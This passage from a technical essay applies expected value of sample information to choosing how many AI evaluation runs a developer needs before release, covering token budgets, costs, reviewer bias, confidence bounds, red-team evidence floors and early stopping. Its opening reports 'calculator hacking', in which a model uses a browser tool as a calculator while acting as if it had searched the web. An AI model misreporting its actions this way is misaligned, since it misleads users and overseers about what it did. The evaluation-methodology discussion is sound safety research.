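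The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. If the break-even rate had been 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have supported the wrong decision, and running more conversations would only have made the developer more confident in that decision. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, and estimate that fixing these would have reduced the largest remaining error to a factor of about 2.5. Comparing forecasts with outcomes at each release also reduces $\omega$, because the developer can correct for a recurring bias.

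More data does not solve this problem in other fields either. California collects reports of "disengagements" from companies that test self-driving cars. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that companies choose different routes, vehicles and conditions, so the reports can't be used to rank their systems by safety. Driving more miles on easy roads would make a company's figures more precise, but it wouldn't make them comparable with those of other companies.

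### More runs or longer runs

Stopping a run too early biases the result. Language models read and write text in units called tokens, and evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use on a task. If the agent could have succeeded with more tokens, the test underestimates its ability. When the test measures a dangerous capability, this makes the model look safer than it is.

*More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how the token cap affects the length of cybersecurity task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly two hours to 14. On one simulated network attack, estimated to take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

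The gain varies greatly between benchmarks. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared typical published budgets with much larger ones:

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
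| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Software | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found uneven returns in security tests. Success on the hacking benchmark Cybench rose with the budget, but on BOTS v1, a benchmark for defenders, runs that spent more did not necessarily score higher.

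Longer runs leave money for fewer of them. With a total budget of $S$ tokens and $t$ tokens per run, the developer can afford $S/t$ runs, and the variance of the error in its estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 t}{S} + \omega(t)^2.$$

Here $\omega(t)$ is the standard deviation of the developer's uncertainty about how much the cap lowers the measured score. As $t$ rises, the first term grows and the second normally shrinks. For example, a billion tokens allow 400 runs of 2.5 million tokens or 20 runs of 50 million. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, the sampling errors are 2.5 and 11.2 percentage points, respectively. The short runs are more informative only if the developer can predict the gain from the larger cap to within about 11 points.

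The choice between short and long runs therefore depends on both the total budget and the benchmark. On FrontierMath, the gain from a tenfold increase in tokens varied between models by about 11 points around its average. That uncertainty remains after a developer corrects for the average gain, so short runs are better below a total of about 186 million tokens and long runs are better above it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain is so small and consistent that short runs are nearly always better. These calculations assume that runs are independent. If there are few tasks, extra short runs mostly repeat the same ones, which favours longer runs.

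McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Using ten attempts raised the score from 50% to 78% on the medical benchmark HealthBench, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, where the newest models did better with one long attempt. The right set-up depends on what real users, including malicious ones, would do. If an attacker can try ten times, the relevant failure rate for the release decision is the chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds.

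### What runs cost

A single run costs anywhere from a few dollars to hundreds. AISI and the security company Irregular ran cybersecurity evaluations in early 2026 with limits of 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns. According to a secondary summary, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, the 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, which introduces the stopping tool optstop, says that single tasks in some agent benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

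The 500 dollars a run in example A is therefore realistic for long agent tasks, and the 20 dollars in example B is realistic for shorter ones. At 50 dollars a run, the best test in A had about 1,600 runs, assuming independent and unbiased runs, but few agent benchmarks have that many distinct tasks.

Harder tasks cost more to run. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, fitted the cost of a run to the time a person would need for the same task and found that doubling that time roughly doubled the cost. In AISI's data, cost rises at a similar or slightly slower rate. Under Bova's rule, if an evaluation has the same number of tasks in each doubling of length from 1 to 64 minutes, the tasks longer than 32 minutes take about half the budget.

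Bova assumes that an evaluator short of money drops the hardest tasks first. Bova simulated evaluations of steadily improving models to see when each evaluation would detect that a model had crossed a danger threshold, set at tasks that take a person about two weeks. An evaluator that added up success rates, with more weight on harder tasks, often detected the crossing late or never. One that fitted a curve of success against task length detected it on time, even with a much smaller budget. However, Bova generated the simulated results from the same kind of curve, which favours the second method. With real models, the curve might bend beyond the longest task in the test.

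Running fewer long tasks is usually better than dropping them all, which replaces sampling error with bias. If long and short tasks matter equally and their results vary equally, the variance for a given budget is smallest when the number of runs on each kind is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per run. A kind of task that costs four times as much per run then gets half as many runs.

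### Raters, drift and repairs

When people or other models score the runs, their standards add another bias. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied a voice-and-video agent that interviews job applicants. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews from March to August 2026. The two main reviewers' scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations on interviews from the same batches, far more than the agent's scores usually varied from one batch to the next. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw average score stopped rising even though the agent was improving.

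Using a single reviewer of unknown strictness keeps $v$ low. A gap of 0.79 between two reviewers suggests that strictness varies with a standard deviation of about 0.56, while individual interviews had a standard deviation of 0.89. The limit on $v$ is the ratio of their squares, $0.89^2/0.56^2$, or about 2.5. Hundreds of interviews scored by one such reviewer would therefore measure the agent's absolute quality about as precisely as two or three interviews free of reviewer bias. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only one pair of reviewers.

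Zhang and Esposito recommend having two reviewers score part of every batch, so that the firm can estimate the difference between their scores and remove it. They treat a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer. Clear criteria also help. The reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all about whether the video froze.

The agent itself also changed between evaluations. Zhang and Esposito model its quality as a random walk, in which uncertainty grows by the same variance $q$ each week. If the variance just after an evaluation is $P$, it reaches $D^2$ after

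$$\frac{D^2-P}{q}$$

weeks. They set $D$ at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change they saw around a software update. With $q$ at about 0.0074 and $P$ near 0.003, the answer is about five weeks. The 95% interval runs from one week to 21, because the estimate comes from only 14 batches and most of the movement happened in a few sudden steps. Changes in who was applying for jobs may explain some of it.

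Under this model, drift leaves the expected failure rate unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the value of the original test for a single release decision with linear net benefit. It does make retesting more valuable. Just after the last full batch, the firm's knowledge was equivalent to a few hundred interviews. Five weeks later, this equivalent number, $n_0$, was about 20, which is the variance of one interview (0.79) divided by the current uncertainty (0.04). A developer that can still withdraw or repair a released model should therefore budget for later tests as well as the pre-release one.

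Like any information, those tests have value only if they can change a decision. For repair decisions, Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation has no value, even before subtracting its cost, if the firm has no capacity for repairs or has fixed the repair schedule in advance.

More repair capacity doesn't always make evaluation more valuable. In one example, an agent has two possible faults, exactly one of which is real and would cost 10, and each repair costs 1. A firm that can make only one repair has to guess without an evaluation and expects to gain 4. Knowing which fault is real raises this to 9, so the information is worth 5. A firm that can make both repairs would gain 8 without the evaluation and 9 with it, so the same information is worth only 1.

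The firm in the study received new findings about every two weeks but updated the live agent only three times in five months. Because every part of the service was evaluated, Zhang and Esposito could not measure how much the programme improved the agent, so they calculated how much it would need to achieve to pay for itself. The reviewers' pay came to 7,806 dollars a month, or about 13 dollars per scored recording, including recordings of test versions. By September 2026, applicants were filing about 428 fewer interview complaints a month than expected from the earlier pattern. If each complaint costs the firm 100 dollars, the programme would need to have caused at least 18% of that reduction to break even, not counting the engineers' time.

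## Other rules for choosing the number of runs

### Confidence bounds

A familiar alternative to EVSI starts from a statistical standard instead of a price. The developer picks a failure rate that it won't accept and a level of confidence, then buys enough runs for a clean record to rule that rate out. A model with failure rate $\theta$ passes $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below example A's break-even rate of 0.5%, a model at exactly 0.5% must have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

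$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} = 597.6.$$

The rule therefore requires 598 runs, compared with the 415 that maximize ENBS at 500 dollars a run. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that if a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, its harm rate would be below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

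In example A, a developer that buys 598 runs and releases only after a clean record has an ENBS of about 207,700 dollars, well below the 555,500 of the best test. Most of this loss comes from requiring a clean record, which rejects too many good models, rather than from the extra runs. With the same 598 runs, a developer that releases after up to two failures has an ENBS of 541,800 dollars. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would be worth 4 million dollars to release, but it has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 598 runs. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) makes the same criticism of release reviews that require a model to pass every test in a suite. That convention guards against clearing a bad model but ignores the error of rejecting a good one.

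The 598 figure doesn't depend on the price of a run or the number of uses, so it would be the same for a product with a thousand users or a billion. The 415 figure depends on both, but it also relies on the developer's prior. If the developer releases after one failure in 415 runs, there is still a 27% chance that the true rate is above break-even, and a regulator that doesn't share the prior has no reason to trust that 27%. The confidence bound holds for any prior, which makes it more useful to outsiders. A developer that wants 95% certainty and trusts its prior needs only 499 clean runs, because a Beta(1, 99) prior has the same effect on this calculation as another 99.

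Some release policies use confidence intervals to decide when to continue testing. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a framework for companies that adopt generative AI, sets a minimum threshold and a stricter one for each measure before anyone sees the results. If the confidence interval contains both thresholds, the framework calls for more samples. These extra runs can be worth far less than they cost when the model is close to break-even. In example A, releasing a model with a failure rate of 0.49% gains only 100,000 dollars, but it would take about 1.3 million runs to have an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%. EVSI avoids this problem because it takes into account that a wrong decision costs little when the model is near break-even.

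### Stopping at a target precision

The optstop tool, which Pilditch developed at the UK AI Security Institute, keeps sampling until the estimate of a model's success rate is precise enough, rather than fixing the number of runs in advance. It checks precision separately for each task, which it may repeat many times, and for each group of tasks.

Its main rule stops sampling when the 97% credible interval, the range that contains the success rate with 97% posterior probability, is narrower than a chosen width, by default five percentage points. The second rule, a fallback for noisy cases, fits a line to the recent interval widths and stops sampling when the line is nearly flat, because more runs are then adding little precision. If neither rule applies, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

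For pass-or-fail tasks, optstop models each task as having its own success rate. It treats the log-odds of these rates as draws from a normal distribution, and estimates that distribution's mean and spread from all the tasks in the group. The estimate for a task with few runs therefore also uses results from the other tasks, which matters because optstop doesn't run every task the same number of times.

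Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval width by five before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be narrower than one percentage point.

Pilditch tried the tool on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 tasks repeated ten times. Every planned run went ahead while the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from zero to one. AISI notes that leaner designs would save less. Ten repeats per task is generous, since repeats usually add little after the first few. These trials never triggered the safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, so Pilditch tested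 it separately. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

For a release decision, the larger problem is that the width of an interval doesn't measure consequences. Using example A's beta prior in place of optstop's hierarchical model gives a rough idea of what the defaults would do there. Before any testing, the 97% interval is zero to 3.5%. That is already narrower than five points, so the rule would stop before the first run, while the decision is still unsettled. With the safeguard, the rule would stop after 250 runs with no failures. But the safeguard applies only if the developer counts failures as the "successes" to be measured, because counting passes gives a score near 99%, which never triggers it.

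The rule can also require more runs than the decision needs. A model that fails half the time needs about 1,900 independent runs to reach an interval of five points. In example B, ten failures in the first 20 runs would raise the expected failure rate to 9.2%, above the break-even rate of 5%, and the developer could hold the model back without doing the remaining runs. The software also keeps each task's rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability, which matters when failures are rare. Example A's prior gives a 22% chance that the failure rate is below 0.25%.

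*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) argues that a wide interval matters economically only if better information would change a deployment enough to pay for the measurement. In its example of 150 management tasks from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software work, using the available quality estimates to choose a model for each task gives a total cost of $70,625. That is about $1,000 less than using the best single model for every task. Choosing with the information missing from those estimates would save roughly another $35,000, a value of information that the width of an interval does not show.

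### Predicting results instead of running tests

Other recent methods save runs by predicting some of the results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the pattern in the scores. Their method uses a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its other scores, with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. That error is too large to tell whether a failure rate is above or below 0.5%, as example A requires.

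Such predictions could still supply a prior. If the errors are normally distributed, a median error of 3.93 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. For a benchmark on which the model passes about half the tasks, the prediction is then roughly as informative as 74 independent runs. A developer that has the prediction should expect to gain less from running the benchmark, and EVSI would measure how much less.

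*Select, Label, Evaluate* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for reducing the number of test examples that people have to label. The methods choose the most informative examples and use weights to correct for the uneven selection. Across 18 language datasets, they cut labelling by up to 95% while keeping the estimated score within one percentage point of the full result. The paper also proposes stopping when the weighted and unweighted estimates nearly agree. Agreement is a weak signal of accuracy, because two estimates from the same small sample can both be wrong. If every example has the same chance of selection, the two estimates agree from the first example onward. In example A, even an error of one percentage point is twice the break-even rate.

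### Evidence floors for red-team tests

A red team tries to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur calculates how many of its attempts must fail to justify releasing the model, using a rule that accounts for the consequences of mistakes. The rule compares a possible elevated harm rate $p_u$ with a possible acceptable rate $p_s = r p_u$. With $r=0.5$, the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

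Let $O_0$ be the prior odds that the rate is elevated, and let $\Lambda$ be the likelihood ratio, the probability of the results under the elevated rate divided by their probability under the acceptable rate. Bayes' rule gives posterior odds of $O_0\Lambda$. If releasing an unsafe model costs $L_r$ times as much as an unnecessary delay, release is the better choice when $O_0\Lambda \le 1/L_r$. After $n$ clean runs,

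$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n,$$

so a clean record justifies release only if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(L_rO_0)}{\ln\big[(1-p_s)/(1-p_u)\big]} \approx \frac{\ln(L_rO_0)}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, the floor is 915 runs for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. At $500 a run, 92,097 runs would cost about $46 million. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items.

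The floor is 915 runs because the alternative is a model that still fails 0.5% of the time. If the alternative never failed, 459 runs would be enough, since a model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 1% chance of passing them all. But a model that fails 0.5% of the time would pass all 459 only about one time in ten, so a clean record is unlikely under both hypotheses. Each pass therefore separates them about half as well as it would if the alternative never failed. The factor $1-r$ in the formula accounts for this and doubles the number of runs.

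In EVSI terms, this floor is a minimum useful test size for a developer that considers only two harm rates, so a test of that size isn't necessarily worth buying. Suppose the developer in example A used 915 runs and released only if there were no failures. Under its own prior, the chance of no failures is under 10%, and the test would have an ENBS of about −$65,500. If the developer could release after up to four failures, the same runs would have an ENBS of $445,500.

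The floor also depends heavily on its inputs. If the two possible rates in example A are 1% and 0.25%, releasing loses 5 million dollars at the higher rate and gains 2.5 million at the lower, so the loss ratio is 2 instead of 100. With that ratio and A's prior odds of about 61 to 39 that the true rate is above break-even, the floor falls to 151 runs. If the acceptable rate were 0.5%, as in Kaur's first case, releasing an acceptable model would gain nothing, so no number of clean runs would be enough.

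For very rare harms, a better procedure helps more than a longer list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If three independent campaigns all fail, they satisfy a standard that would otherwise take 9,204 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But to know those success rates, the red team has to try its methods on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe. A hundred probes within one campaign count as a single trial, because each depends on the ones before it.

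*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of rare harmful outputs by sampling from an unsafe version of the model, created by altering the model's internal activity. This version produces harmful outputs more often, so the method corrects for that by weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, it can estimate harm probabilities near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful output. Each estimate is for one prompt, so the developer still has to decide which prompts represent real use.

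### Detection models

Dangerous-capability tests ask how far a model's abilities go. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, wrote an early formal model of such testing. They place dangers on a single scale of severity $y$ and describe a set of tests by its sensitivity $r(y)$, the rate at which it detects abilities at each level. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If the model's true level is $y_t$, the chance of missing that it has passed a danger threshold $y^*$ is

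$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

In their illustrations, the threshold is at 5 on a scale of 10 and AI systems advance by one unit per period. A weak set of tests, with a constant sensitivity that works out to 0.5, has just under a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing. If its sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, that chance rises to 40%. The average delay before detection falls from about 1.5 periods to 1.27, but only because the average leaves out the crossings that the tests miss. An evaluator that reported only the delay would mistake the worse set of tests for an improvement.

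The detection model doesn't include losses, prices or the number of runs, so it can't choose a test size for example A by itself. If any failure counts as detection and the developer will accept a 5% chance of missing a failure rate of 0.5%, the test again needs 598 runs, because the calculation is the same as for the confidence bound. The model is more useful for dividing effort between levels of difficulty. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current frontier against tests for more severe dangers.

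Bova's 2025 simulations added the cost of runs to this kind of analysis. Developers also allow for late detection by acting before a model reaches the danger level. Google DeepMind's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes, sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag when a model may reach a critical capability before the next risk assessment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a behaviour, then extrapolates the upper tail of those probabilities to the much larger number of queries in deployment. Such forecasts could give an EVSI calculation a prior for harms that the developer has never seen.

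### Permission to stop early

EVSI for a fixed number of runs assumes that the developer buys the whole test before seeing any results. A developer that can look at each result and then decide whether to continue has more options. One of them is to buy 415 runs whatever happens, so its best plan must be worth at least as much as the best fixed test:

$$\max_{\text{stopping plans}} E[\text{value of decision} - \text{cost of runs used}] \;\ge\; \max_n \text{ENBS}(n).$$

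The best fixed-size ENBS is therefore a lower bound on the net value of a testing programme that can stop early, as long as looking at the results costs nothing.

Example A shows how loose this bound can be. The simplest stopping plan keeps the original test but ends it as soon as there are too many failures for release. Stopping early never changes the decision, so EVSI stays the same and only the cost falls.

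| Maximum runs | Failures allowed | Average runs used | ENBS, all runs bought | ENBS, stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 110 | 451,800 | 497,000 |
| 415 | 1 | 247 | 555,500 | 639,600 |
| 598 | 2 | 374 | 541,800 | 653,700 |
| 598 | 0 | 194 | 207,700 | 409,900 |
| 915 | 0 | 231 | −65,500 | 276,600 |

(ENBS is in dollars, at 500 dollars a run.)

With early stopping, a maximum of 598 runs is better than 415, because tests of bad models use few of the extra runs. The clean-record rules also become much cheaper. Early stopping makes an even bigger difference when runs are expensive. At 3,000 dollars a run, no fixed-size test is worth running in example A, but a test of up to 200 runs that stops at the first failure has an ENBS of about 222,600 dollars. A negative ENBS at every fixed size therefore doesn't prove that a developer should skip testing.

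The best possible plan would also stop early for good results. The developer can find it by working backwards from the largest test it could afford. After $n$ runs and $k$ failures, with posterior mean $m$ and a run cost of $c$, the value of the best plan from that point on is

$$W(n,k) = \max\{0,\; NL(\theta^*-m),\; -c + m\,W(n+1,k+1) + (1-m)\,W(n+1,k)\}.$$

The three terms are the values of holding back, releasing and buying another run. With a maximum of 2,000 runs, there are about two million combinations of $n$ and $k$, which a laptop can handle easily. Larger problems need a shortcut. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton point out in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that analysts usually assume, as the knowledge gradient does, that only one more test will follow, even when many are available. They propose using the statistical properties of large samples to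 value a whole sequence of tests.

Early stopping is worth less when results arrive together. A developer that runs all 415 trials in parallel overnight has paid for all of them by the time it sees the results. It could run them in batches so that it can stop early, but this would be slower.

Stopping early also invalidates ordinary confidence bounds. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing a 598-run test that allows no failures. If the developer responds to a single failure by extending the test to 947 runs, where the usual bound allows one failure, the model's total probability of passing rises to 7.6%. Bayesian posteriors don't have this problem as long as the prior was fixed in advance, because once the results of the runs are known, the reason for stopping gives no further information about the failure rate.

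"Anytime-valid" bounds remain correct no matter how often the developer checks the results. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to stop sampling once the error rate is clearly above or below a limit. Its formula would need about 131,600 clean runs to establish a failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence, mostly because it allows for the largest possible variance, while the variance of rare failures is very small. A sequential likelihood-ratio test that compares rates of 0.5% and 0.1% needs only 747 clean runs for the same protection.

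Sequential methods save the most when the answer is obvious. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used results from 395 language models to decide which ones belonged in the top three on the knowledge test MMLU. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation for all 395 models, but 31% for the twenty with the highest scores. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient evaluation methods, warns that comparing closely matched models may require almost the whole benchmark.

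### Sequential EVSI in medical trials

Health economists have calculated EVSI for trials that can stop early. In *Expected Value of Sample Information*, Flight, Julious and colleagues (2021) planned a hypothetical trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke. They compared a fixed trial of 292 patients with four designs that had two or five looks at the data. In their base case, one of the two-look designs had an ENBS of £5.46 million, compared with £5.22 million for the fixed trial. The other three designs did worse than the fixed trial.

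These results don't contradict the lower bound. The trials stopped according to a clinical measure, word-finding ability, which in the base case was uncorrelated with the costs and quality-of-life outcomes. Such a rule can stop a trial when more data would be valuable. When Flight and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.8, all four sequential designs beat the fixed one. The best design's advantage in the base case is also uncertain, because it depended on a correction for the bias that early stopping causes in ordinary estimates. Without the correction, the design's ENBS was about 5.0 million pounds.

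A stopping rule based on value avoids the mismatch. *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials* (Flight, Brennan and colleagues, 2025) applied one to data from three completed British trials. For the speech therapy, the expected net benefit was 108.8 million pounds with the sequential design and 107.3 million with the best fixed size. The gain was below 1% in the other two trials, which tested surgery for shoulder fractures and a drug for hand arthritis. In the arthritis trial, the sequential design would also have needed almost as many patients as the best fixed size. For the fracture trial, *Cost-effective clinical trial design* estimates that value-based stopping would have reduced the expected sample by 38% and the cost by about 13%, with a 0.92 probability of the same recommendation.

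Follow-up in a medical trial can take a year or more, so many patients may join before the first results arrive. A model evaluation usually produces results much sooner, so an AI developer should be able to skip a larger share of its planned runs.

### The objection from subjective inputs

The main objection to EVSI is that its answer depends on a prior and losses that reasonable people dispute. In example A, doubling the strength of the prior cut the best ENBS from 555,500 dollars to 9,400. *The performance of a Bayesian value-based sequential clinical trial design* finds that, for the arthritis trial, a sequential trial is best if the prior mean benefit is within about 12,000 pounds per patient of zero, and that no trial should be run if it is more than about 16,000 pounds from zero.

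Defenders of EVSI can reply that fixed rules depend on the same judgments but leave them unstated. Suppose all wrong releases are equally bad, and so are all wrong rejections. A developer that releases only when it is 95% sure that the model is acceptable then behaves as if a wrong release were 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Someone also has to choose optstop's width of five points, and keeping that default for every product treats trivial and dangerous applications alike. Kaur states a loss ratio and prior odds, so a critic can replace the 100 with another number and see how the floor changes.

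The reply is right about where the judgments are, but it doesn't address incentives. A developer under pressure to release can choose a confident prior and calculate that no test is worthwhile, which it can't do under a rule set by someone else. A regulator could therefore require a minimum test based on its own losses and prior, and let the developer use EVSI to decide on any further testing. Srivastava makes a similar division, using EVSI to decide whether to pay for a pilot and a confidence bound to help decide whether to expand.

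People who disagree about the prior may find it easier to agree on the size of a test than on whether to pay for one. In example A, at 500 dollars a run, three of the four priors tried earlier justified a fixed test. The best size under those three was between 313 and 415 runs, although the ENBS ranged from 9,400 dollars to 1.34 million dollars.
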